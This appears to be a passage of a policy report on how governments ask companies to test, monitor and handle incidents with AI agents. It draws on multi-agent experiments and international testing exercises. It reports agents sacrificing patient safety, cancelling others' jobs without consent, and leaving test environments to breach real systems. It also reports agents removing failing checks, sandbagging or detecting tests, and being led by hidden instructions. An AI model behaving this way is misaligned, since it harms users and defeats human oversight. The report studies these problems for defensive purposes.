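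In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal meant treating at least 27. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. To stay within the budget, the program could treat at most 14 patients, half the number with sepsis. The agents had to choose which goal to miss.

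The teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

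Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Each programmer worked on its own part. Teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where the differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

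They then tried several remedies. Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. This brought the teams close to the single agent's results in almost every case, though a gap of 8 points remained on the news task with Opus 4.6.

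A similar combination worked best in a third set of tests, in which teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. Since all the models came from one company, teams built on other developers' models may behave differently. The tasks also require a choice between two goals, which many office jobs don't. The wholesaler's invoice agents can be both careful and cheap most of the time, so their gap might be much smaller.

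### An experiment with agents for different users

Unlike Srinivasan and colleagues' agents, which had a common task, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) act for different people who need the same limited resource. The study compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in the team could message each other.

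| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead agent that ranks jobs by value |
| A queue for software changes before a release | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | A shared order of priority and a decision to drop the last change |
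| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Instructions to insist on a same-day booking and complete it |
| A group order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the single agent's rate | A block on checkout until the agent has read its messages |

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of computing jobs. In one scenario, the jobs needed nearly three times the available budget, so somebody had to give up less important work. As the teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Those that acted often spent the budget on jobs they never finished. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for setting priorities, which fits the diffusion of responsibility in the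 other experiment.

The group orders failed because of timing. Users' agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before the request had reached the text it was working from. An identity system would not have helped, because the agents could already identify one another.

More communication did not always improve results, either. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for those that could, on the runs where both versions were available. The agents without messaging still had the calendar and a shared file of patient notes, which may have been all they needed.

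### Which recommendations the experiments support

| Recommendation from IMDA | Evidence from the two experiments |
|---|---|
| Test agents together as well as individually | Strong support, since single agents and teams often behaved differently |
| Allocate responsibilities clearly | Support for naming one lead agent, though IMDA's advice is about people |
| Use agents to monitor other agents | Doubtful, since agents' reviews of each other's work did not reliably help |
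| Enforce rules in the system rather than the prompt | Support in the group orders, but better instructions were enough at the clinic |
| Use structured messages | No direct test |
| Limit shared memory | No direct test, though the shared notes at the clinic seem to have been useful |

The evidence on monitoring is indirect, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested reviews of finished code, while IMDA has in mind agents that watch for anomalies as others work. But the result should still worry a company that plans to add a second agent as its main safeguard, particularly if both run on the same model.

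A lead agent is the most promising addition to IMDA's remedies. In the group orders, letting only the lead check out worked about as well as running the task again. But the lead needs the relevant information and instructions on what to prioritize, which is presumably why the written safety specification helped in the other experiment. Having a lead also gives one agent a great deal of power. If the wholesaler's safety lead can change anything the other agents produce, an attacker who misleads it can change those outputs too.

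System-level enforcement worked best where the failure was easy to define. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams corrected 73% of the orders they had previously got wrong, compared with 46% when they just tried again. At the clinic, the problem was poor judgement about when to displace a routine appointment. Three added instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's. IMDA's preference for fixed rules is sound, but only where someone can write the rule.

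### When the agents belong to different owners

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent orders 500 units of olive oil from a producer's sales agent. The purchasing agent means bottles, but the sales agent counts in cases of twelve, so 6,000 bottles arrive. Each agent has done what its owner wanted, and neither alone would have caused the loss.

IMDA holds organisations accountable for the agents they deploy. If a deal between two companies' agents causes a loss, this principle makes both companies responsible but doesn't settle how to divide the loss. IMDA's advice on outside parties is mainly about suppliers. An organisation should agree with them on security, performance and data protection, and obtain records of what their agents did. IMDA's diagram of responsibilities runs from the model's developer to a single deployer and its users, and leaves out another deployer's agent on the other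 side of a deal. Reid and colleagues don't cover such cases because they assume that one organisation controls all the agents.

The two companies can fill much of the gap with a contract. They could define a unit, cap the size of an order that agents may place alone, and give either side a day to cancel. Without such terms, they would have to rely on ordinary commercial law, which courts developed to handle misunderstandings between people.

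China's Opinions leave part of the problem to platforms, whose rules and user agreements should define the rights and duties of suppliers and customers. This could work well for two agents on the same platform, but if they come from platforms with different rules, somebody has to decide which rules apply.

Contracts don't protect people who never agreed to deal with an agent. Paliskara and colleagues cite OpenAI agents that hijacked a public German wiki in 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to coordinate with the parties affected by incidents during training and testing, which would presumably include the owner of such a website. This practice is voluntary. The agencies' definition of an incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits, so it would exclude an everyday misunderstanding.

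Responsibility can be unclear even inside one laboratory. In the computing experiment, agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work in total, so the laboratory might approve of an agent cancelling a colleague's experiment. Because the laboratory owns the budget, it can decide who may cancel which jobs and build those rules into the agents' permissions. On a public website or in an open market, nobody has the authority to appoint a lead agent or set priorities for everyone, and neither IMDA's framework nor the Chinese Opinions explains who should.

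## How do they ask for agents to be tested before release?

Governments also ask organisations to test agents before release, to check that spending caps, approval rules and restricted tools work. Singapore's IMDA gives the most practical instructions for companies that deploy agents. Government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and elsewhere mostly test the underlying models or write guidance for other testers. Several have also tested agents together and found it hard to produce comparable results.

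### What Singapore asks companies to test

IMDA wants organisations to keep their usual software tests and to test agents for four more things. The food wholesaler could test its invoice agent for these four things as follows.

| What to test | What IMDA has in mind | A test for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | The agent completes the task accurately | It pays the right supplier the right amount |
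| Policy compliance | It follows procedures and asks for approval when it has to | It sends a £6,000 payment to a manager |
| Tool calls | It uses the right tools, permissions and inputs, in the right order | It checks the delivery note before it schedules the payment |
| Robustness | It copes with errors and unusual cases | It stops when the accounts system fails halfway through an invoice |

Singapore's IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole workflow, including its reasoning and tool calls, because a correct result can hide a mistake. For example, an agent might schedule a payment before checking the delivery note. If the payment happened to be right, a tester who looked only at the accounts would miss the mistake. The log of tool calls is more reliable evidence than the agent's written reasoning.

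Agents that will work together also need to be tested as a group, as the sepsis experiment showed. IMDA suggests that these tests check what happens to the other agents when an attacker takes over one of them.

The test environment should be as close to real use as possible without letting the agent do real damage. The wholesaler could copy its accounts system, fill the copy with last year's invoices and connect it to a dummy bank. The dummy bank should sometimes reject a payment or fail to respond, because real banks do.

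IMDA also asks for repeated runs on varied data, including slightly altered versions of the same case. It doesn't specify a number of runs or a pass mark.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the wholesaler tests its agent on 300 invoices and finds no failures. At the usual 95% confidence, this shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still get through 300 independent runs without a failure in about one test out of 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a company with 10,000 invoices a day, that could mean up to 100 failures a day.

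As a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of clean runs gives the highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible, at 95% confidence | Failures a day at 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

One failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

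The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the test invoices resemble real ones. If the wholesaler runs ten invoices 30 times each, it also gets 300 runs, but the ten may not include a credit note or a bill in euros. In the worst case, the agent gets each invoice either always right or always wrong, so the repeats add nothing. Even if it got all ten right, its failure rate could then still be as high as 26%. Repeats are still useful for showing how consistently the agent handles a single invoice.

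A few hundred test runs may be enough for mistakes that staff can easily reverse, such as filing an invoice under the wrong department. But no affordable test could show that the agent will never send £100,000 to the wrong account, so the wholesaler needs a limit in the payment service.

### Testing who can see which data

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singaporean property company, has an internal system of agents that answers employees' questions about the business. CDL wanted to know whether employees could use it to get data they had no right to see. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested this with seven user accounts and four domains of data (property, financial, commercial and hospitality), which gave 28 combinations to check.

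In a case study from IMDA's framework, Knovel logged in with a restricted account and gradually steered the conversation towards data the account was not allowed to access. For example, a user with access only to property data might end up asking about a hotel's revenue last quarter. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received.

Comparing the two users' answers helps testers tell whether the system leaked a figure or invented it. If the restricted user and the authorised user both get a figure of $4.2 million, the system has almost certainly leaked it. If the restricted user gets a different figure, the system may have made it up, which is also a fault but needs a different fix. Knovel also gave the system partly correct versions of its own instructions and tool calls to see whether it would fill in the missing parts.

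IMDA describes the method but refers readers elsewhere for the results, so the case is more useful as a template than as evidence that such systems keep data separate. A company that copies it should first find out what enforces the access rules. A few attempts per combination may be enough if the database checks each user's permissions, but each of the 28 combinations could need hundreds of conversations if the model controls what is revealed.

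### Google's trial with the Singapore government

In August 2025 Google and three Singaporean agencies began a trial of agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would. The trial lasted about four months, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026). It covered three possible uses in government.

| Use | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking government websites | The agent found inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses that testers had planted | The agencies mention no particular failure |
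| Testing chatbots for safety | It coped with many languages and formats | It had difficulty copying long answers, and sometimes opened websites because a malicious chatbot told it to |
| Applying for social assistance | It guided people through complicated applications | In many cases it included personal details that the application did not need |

Planting faults in the websites was a good choice because the testers knew exactly what the agent should find. But the agencies' summaries give no success rates, so readers can't tell how many of the faults the agent missed.

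The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore concludes that agents can reliably test chatbots on a large scale, though with some errors. That seems generous, given IMDA's explanation that the testing agent struggled to reproduce longer responses accurately because it relied on screenshots. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice late in a long answer and the agent garbles that part, whoever grades the answer may pass it.

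In the social assistance case, testers read the agent's reasoning to learn why it disclosed too much. Sometimes it had treated the extra details as relevant, and sometimes it had assumed that it must pass on everything it received. Developers could address the first problem by defining relevance more clearly and the second by instructing the agent to leave things out.

The testers also adapted their attacks to the agent's task. An agent that tests chatbots has to read their answers, so the testers built a chatbot whose answers contained harmful instructions. One remedy IMDA suggests is a list of approved websites, so that the agent can't follow such an instruction to an unknown site.

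### The joint exercise of 2025

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, has tried to find out whether different countries can test agents in the same way. Before turning to agents, it held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. In the February exercise, the network examined whether results changed with the language of the test and how well AI evaluators performed compared with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

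The third exercise, which seems to be the latest to involve the whole network, brought together the European Commission and institutes from eight countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The network published results in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the full report. It does not name the models, because the purpose was to improve testing methods.

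Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks came from a malicious user who wanted, for example, a false identity document. Others came from an honest user but led the agent to a file or website containing a hidden malicious instruction. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as sending information to a contact who has the same name as another.

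| | Model A: larger, closed | Model B: smaller, freely downloadable |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate across languages | 46% | 23% |
| Lowest and highest language | 33% and 57% | 14% and 35% |

The low pass rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent also failed if it refused an honest request or couldn't operate a tool. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. Model A passed 46% of cases on average, but it did not necessarily do something harmful in the other 54%.

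An agent can look safer because it is less capable. Canada's testers found both agents harder to mislead with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The testers think this is mainly because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expect them to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

### Why the scores were hard to compare

The sample was small, and each agent attempted each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between languages.

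Translation added more uncertainty. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, including parts of the tools' code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail even though the agent had done everything right. Some tools were unrealistic even before translation. For example, agents often used a search format that works on the software site GitHub but not on the simulated version.

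People also disagreed about what counted as safe, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In doubtful cases, some annotators chose pass or fail, while others preferred "not applicable". The Canadian and French chapters of the report give different English pass rates for Model A, 57% and 60%, perhaps because they counted the doubtful cases differently.

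Two other models acted as judges. Depending on the language, one judge's verdicts differed from those of human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as innocent. If annotators pass 46 out of 100 runs and a judge wrongly passes another 25, the agent's score rises from 46% to 71%.

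A company can't easily avoid automated judges, because one person would need 500 hours to read the logs of 3,000 runs at ten minutes each. IMDA suggests dividing the work. Ordinary software can check whether the invoice agent called the right tool with the right amount, and a model or a person can assess whatever needs interpretation. The wholesaler should still have someone check a sample of the model's verdicts, and treat frequent disagreement as a fault in the test.

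### The hacking tests

The UK led the other half of the exercise, which tested agents' hacking skills. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that British and Australian testers ran it with the EU's AI Office. Two freely downloadable models, labelled E and F, had ten attempts at each of 119 security puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text. A high score is a sign of danger because it means the model could help an attacker.

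The choice of puzzle set affected the scores most. One set contained 40 professional-level puzzles and the other 79 easier ones. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference.

Seah and colleagues also examined whether the agents had a large enough budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, but doubling the budget hardly helped. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models, and in later British tests larger budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks. Testers should therefore try several budgets to find out what a new model can do.

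Many attempts ran into faults in the test environment. A search for typical error messages found them in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable agents could probably have worked around most of the faults, but the scores may still underestimate both models. The statistical analysis also shows that Model E got worse when testers increased the randomness of its output, but the list of key findings wrongly attributes the decline to Model F.

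Model E was inconsistent on 49% of the puzzles in the easier set, solving them in some attempts but not in others. Model F was inconsistent on 57%. How testers should score such results depends on what they want to know. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, it is practically certain to succeed at least once in ten runs but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. The chance of at least one success is the right measure for a hacker's assistant, since a single break-in is enough. The chance of succeeding in every run is better for an invoice agent, because suppliers expect it to pay them correctly every time.

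### Agents that finish the job and still leak

In a follow-up exercise, Singapore's and South Korea's institutes examined whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that they tested three agents on 12 tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. Each institute built its own test system for the same scenarios, so a fault in one system was less likely to distort both sets of results.

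TinyFish's *Agents that complete the task can still leak* reports that the best agent met about 85% of the criteria for correctness and 84% of those for safety. But only 40% of its runs were fully correct and fully safe, and the weakest agent had no such runs. An agent can meet most criteria and still fail at least one in most runs. If a task has six independent criteria and an agent meets each one 85% of the time, it meets all six in only 38% of runs.

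Some agents leaked data despite explicit instructions on how to handle it. They also invented company policies when they couldn't find the real ones, and assumed that failed steps had succeeded. A company that measures only whether the agent finished the job would miss most of this. The wholesaler should count how many of its test invoices pass every check, rather than average the results of the checks.

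### What the American, British and Japanese institutes do

The US institute, CAISI, has focused on agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection that takes control of an agent. In an evaluation published in January 2025, it and British specialists wrote new attacks against an agent that had resisted most known ones. The new attacks succeeded far more often, so a good score against published attacks may mean only that the developer already knew about them.

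The American testers also repeated each attack, because a real attacker can try more than once. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The testers reported results separately for each of the attacker's goals, because an average gives a harmless nuisance the same weight as the theft of a database.

The UK AI Security Institute mainly tests what the most advanced models can do, including hacking and working alone for long periods. It also publishes Inspect, free software for running such tests, which the participants used for the hacking half of the joint exercise. Using the same software removes one source of differences between laboratories' results, though any fault in it will affect every laboratory that uses it.

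In September 2024, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to evaluating AI systems built on language models. Its ten headings include fairness, privacy, security, robustness and data quality, and it gives examples of what an evaluator might check under each. None of the headings is about tool calls or permissions. A Japanese company could use the guide to check the text its agent writes, but would need something like IMDA's list to check the agent's actions.

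The US government has added two programmes since July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. If developers have not seen the test data, a model is less likely to score well by having learned the answers in training. In August, weeks after rogue agents had breached several companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

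### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

NIST has also drafted guidance for people who run their own tests. The draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and was open for comment until 31 March 2026, ExecutiveGov reports. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

The international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), built on this draft in its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance does not yet cover tests of agents, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources. Members presented the guidance in Seoul in July 2026 and plan to give particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions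 in AI measurement* (2026).

NAAIMES tells evaluators to write down what they want to measure and why, then look for a benchmark that measures it and is neither too easy nor too hard. If every leading model scores 98%, for example, the benchmark is too easy to distinguish between them.

Next, evaluators adjust the prompts and settings until the model performs as well as their question requires, which NAAIMES calls capability elicitation. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because a model that scores badly with a clumsy prompt may do much better for a criminal who keeps trying. Evaluators should make these adjustments on different tasks from those they use for the final score, or they may end up with a prompt that happens to suit those particular tasks. NAAIMES regards using the same tasks for both as one of the most common and serious mistakes.

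As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. If the wholesaler had 200 test invoices, it might use four to experiment, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test. Even if the agent handled all 46 correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 6%. A company that mainly wants proof of reliability should probably keep far more tasks for the final test.

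Evaluators should also run each task several times, report the uncertainty, and keep full logs with the exact version and settings of the model. The logs can reveal cheating. NAAIMES lists cases where models looked up the answers online, removed checks they were failing, or found a solution file left in the test environment. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not need it and using another model to search the logs for cheating. An agent that removes a failing check in a test might do the same to the wholesaler's accounts, so testers should report such behaviour instead of just discarding the run.

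### Measuring uplift

A benchmark can show that a model accurately answers questions about a subject such as dangerous chemistry, but not whether it would help anyone do harm. The information might be easy to find elsewhere, or too difficult for a beginner to use. Uplift studies try to measure how much a model helps by comparing what people can do with and without it. NIST published its draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

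In a typical study, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, usually a harmless one that requires similar skills. One group can use an internet search, and the other can also use the model. If ten of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the model seems to have raised the success rate from 20% to 30%. But with groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a decrease of about seven percentage points to an increase of 27. Researchers would need several hundred people in each group to measure an effect of this size with any confidence, and volunteers with the right background may be scarce.

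The comparison group is also becoming harder to define, because ordinary search engines now provide AI-written answers. If both groups get help from AI, the study measures only how much better one system is than another. If an agent does most of the task, the result depends less on what the person learned than on what the agent could do and what it refused to do. A study of agents should therefore record how much of the work the volunteers did.

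### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on an agent behaving in a test as it would in real use. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues noticed agents that appeared to detect that they were in a simulation, at least twice for Model A and five times for Model B in English alone. One agent created a false identity and used it to submit an official application, then advised using "such simulations" responsibly. It may have complied only because it treated the task as an exercise, so the test could have made it look more dangerous than it was. It is more worrying when a test makes an agent look less dangerous than it is, as in TC260's examples of models that deliberately did worse in tests.

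NAAIMES asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test. But a model may recognise one without mentioning it, and researchers have no established way to measure how often this happens. Realistic tools and data make tests harder to recognise. The wholesaler's agent is less likely to notice a test if the invoices contain real suppliers' odd formats and spelling mistakes than if they all come from "Test Company Ltd" and add up to round numbers.

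The tested system can also differ from the one customers use. NAAIMES warns that the company running a model may compress it to save money or change its settings, and average scores may not reveal that anything is wrong. The wholesaler should therefore test the agent through the same service, with the same model version and permissions, that it will use for real payments. It can then let the agent handle a few low-value invoices under close supervision and compare its error rate with that in the tests. If the agent makes many more mistakes on real invoices, the test was too easy, and the wholesaler should find out why before letting the agent pay larger ones.

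## What do they ask for once an agent is running?

Tests cannot reproduce everything an agent will meet in real use, so governments also ask for safeguards that start at release. Singapore's IMDA gives the most detailed advice, all of it voluntary. The EU's AI Act will make some of these safeguards compulsory for high-risk systems. Providers will need a plan for monitoring their systems in use. Deployers will have to keep logs for at least six months and, if a system seems to pose a risk, stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

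### Releasing an agent in stages

IMDA suggests limiting a new agent's users, its tools or the systems it can reach, then gradually relaxing those limits. If the food wholesaler's invoice agent gets 2% of payments wrong, it will make 20 errors a day at full volume but only two if the company starts with 100 payments a day.

GovTech, the Singapore government's digital agency, released coding agents this way. It gave staff Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only its own employees could use the agents, because a small group in one organisation is easier to train than a whole government. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol and could work only on lower-risk systems. In the second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case, GovTech is extending access to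 developers in other agencies, then to vendors and contractors, and is allowing connections to approved tools, starting with the design program Figma.

GovTech used the first phase to prepare for the second. It began setting up central logging, tried a safer way to connect agents to tools, and had testers attack the new safeguards. It also found that approval requests burdened the people answering them, so users can now let an agent run some commands in a sandbox without asking for approval.

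GovTech seems to have built its central logging while the agents were already in use, so its records were probably poorest early on, when it knew least about the agents. It also doesn't say what result would have delayed the second phase. The wholesaler could set such a condition in advance, for example by moving the agent to full volume only after a month without a payment to the wrong account.

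### Logs, alerts and the decision to stop

If the invoice agent reads three documents for each of its 1,000 daily payments, it produces at least 4,000 log entries a day, far more than anyone will read. IMDA therefore advises organisations to decide what they need the logs for and to concentrate on risky actions, such as moving money or changing database records. Logs should cover the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the model's reasoning so that staff can work out where a failure began, and nobody should be able to delete the record of that failure.

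An alert can come from a fixed rule (such as a limit on repeated calls to one tool), statistical software that looks for unusual behaviour, or a second agent. IMDA wants organisations to decide beforehand how to respond to each type of alert. At the wholesaler, a slightly slow payment could wait for the weekly review. An attempt to open the personnel files would halt the agent until someone had investigated. If an intruder had taken control of the agent, staff would shut it down and pay invoices by hand.

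IMDA doesn't suggest where to set the thresholds, which is the hard part. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 payments a day, and the statistical software flags 90% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones. If 1% of payments are wrong, staff get about 29 alerts a day, of which nine are justified. If the agent improves until only 0.1% are wrong, they still get about 21 alerts a day, but only one is justified. That alert is harder to spot among the false ones, and staff have good reason to stop taking the alerts seriously.

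The leading developers use AI to read the logs. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told Congress in October that these developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because of the volume of data. US agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). A company with one invoice agent can follow that advice cheaply by having a clerk read a random sample of the day's payments, including ones that raised no alert.

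### When something changes

An agent may change within months of passing its tests. The supplier may update the model, or the wholesaler may add a tool or begin buying from abroad. IMDA recommends listing in advance which changes trigger a review. The list should include changes to the technology, the business and the law, and any decline in the agent's performance.

| Type of change | Review IMDA suggests | Example for the invoice agent |
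|---|---|---|
| Minor | A lighter review | Clearer wording in the prompt |
| Material | A full governance review | A new model, or a higher limit for payments without approval |
| Critical, affecting high-stakes decisions | An immediate new risk assessment | Permission to change suppliers' bank details |

Treating a reworded prompt as a minor change is hard to reconcile with IMDA's own warning that small modifications can have large effects in a complex system. If a clerk changes "pay invoices that match the order" to "pay invoices promptly", the agent may start paying invoices that don't match. The wholesaler could keep the lighter review and still rerun its test invoices after every change, since the tests already exist and software can score most of the results.

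### What NIST found missing

Monitoring is much less settled than these recommendations suggest. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, collects the problems practitioners face. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories.

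| Category | What the wholesaler might monitor | A difficulty that Rao and colleagues record |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The share of payments that are correct | Gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operations | Outages and delays | Logs are scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Whether staff still read invoices before approving them | Researchers know little about how people and AI change each other's behaviour |
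| Security | Attacks through suppliers' documents | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Whether the company keeps its logs for long enough | The rules are complex |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether small suppliers wait longer for their money | Measures of benefit to people are lacking |

Gradual decline is hard to detect, partly because small samples can miss it. If staff check 50 payments a week and the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, they still have about a one-in-five chance of finding no errors that week. Checking 500 would make the rise much clearer but take ten times as long. Staff may also learn of an error late, for instance when a supplier complains six weeks after the agent underpaid an invoice.

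Some difficulties affect every category. Experts said that monitoring is expensive and that it lacks trusted standards and qualified staff. Some were unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly, or where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents, and each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria. One participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which would leave out most of the wholesaler's mistakes.

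Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected them. The report collects expert opinion and doesn't measure how common or serious each problem is. The workshops took place a year before the agent incidents of summer 2026, so they may understate the problems specific to agents. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that introduces the report, lists basic questions as still open, including how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

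### The American practices for incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that models had left their test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical safeguards; get the organisation and its staff ready |
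| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The three agencies add that the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. In its press release, the NSA urges all organisations that use SI to adopt them. That seems too broad. A company like the wholesaler could use the advice on running drills and scoring the severity of incidents, but it isn't training a model that it would need to contain.

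The agencies use the term "SI control incident" for a significant breach of the operator's limits that an agent commits without being instructed to. If the invoice agent raised its own payment limit to clear a backlog, that would probably count, even if every supplier received the right amount. If the payment service blocked the attempt, it would be a near-miss, which the agencies also want organisations to define and score. But if a fraudster's hidden text led the agent to pay the wrong account, the agencies would treat the payment as instructed and the case as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction helps in finding the cause, but a clerk who notices a strange payment cannot yet know which kind of incident it is, so staff need one procedure for the first hour that works for both.

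Johnson reports that the agencies also want senior executives, once they know the risks, to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Executives are better placed to approve a restart than an emergency stop, because a restart can wait for a meeting. For emergencies, the agencies also ask for ways to stop an agent rapidly.

Few organisations seem ready for such incidents. Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that not many have updated their response plans to cover AI. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services says in a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026) that organisations deploy AI faster than they revise their plans. Neither gives figures, but both work with companies that have had incidents.

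Saul's talk was part of a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for adding AI to existing incident response plans (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST published the workshop's findings in November as IR 8621. Their scope is wider than that of the October practices, covering both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the work still to do, which includes updating the agency's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, collecting evidence and sharing information better, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users each have to do. The last item matters most to the wholesaler. If its agent misbehaves after a model update, explaining the failure takes both the wholesaler's payment records and the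 supplier's knowledge of what changed in the model.

### Who must report what, and how fast

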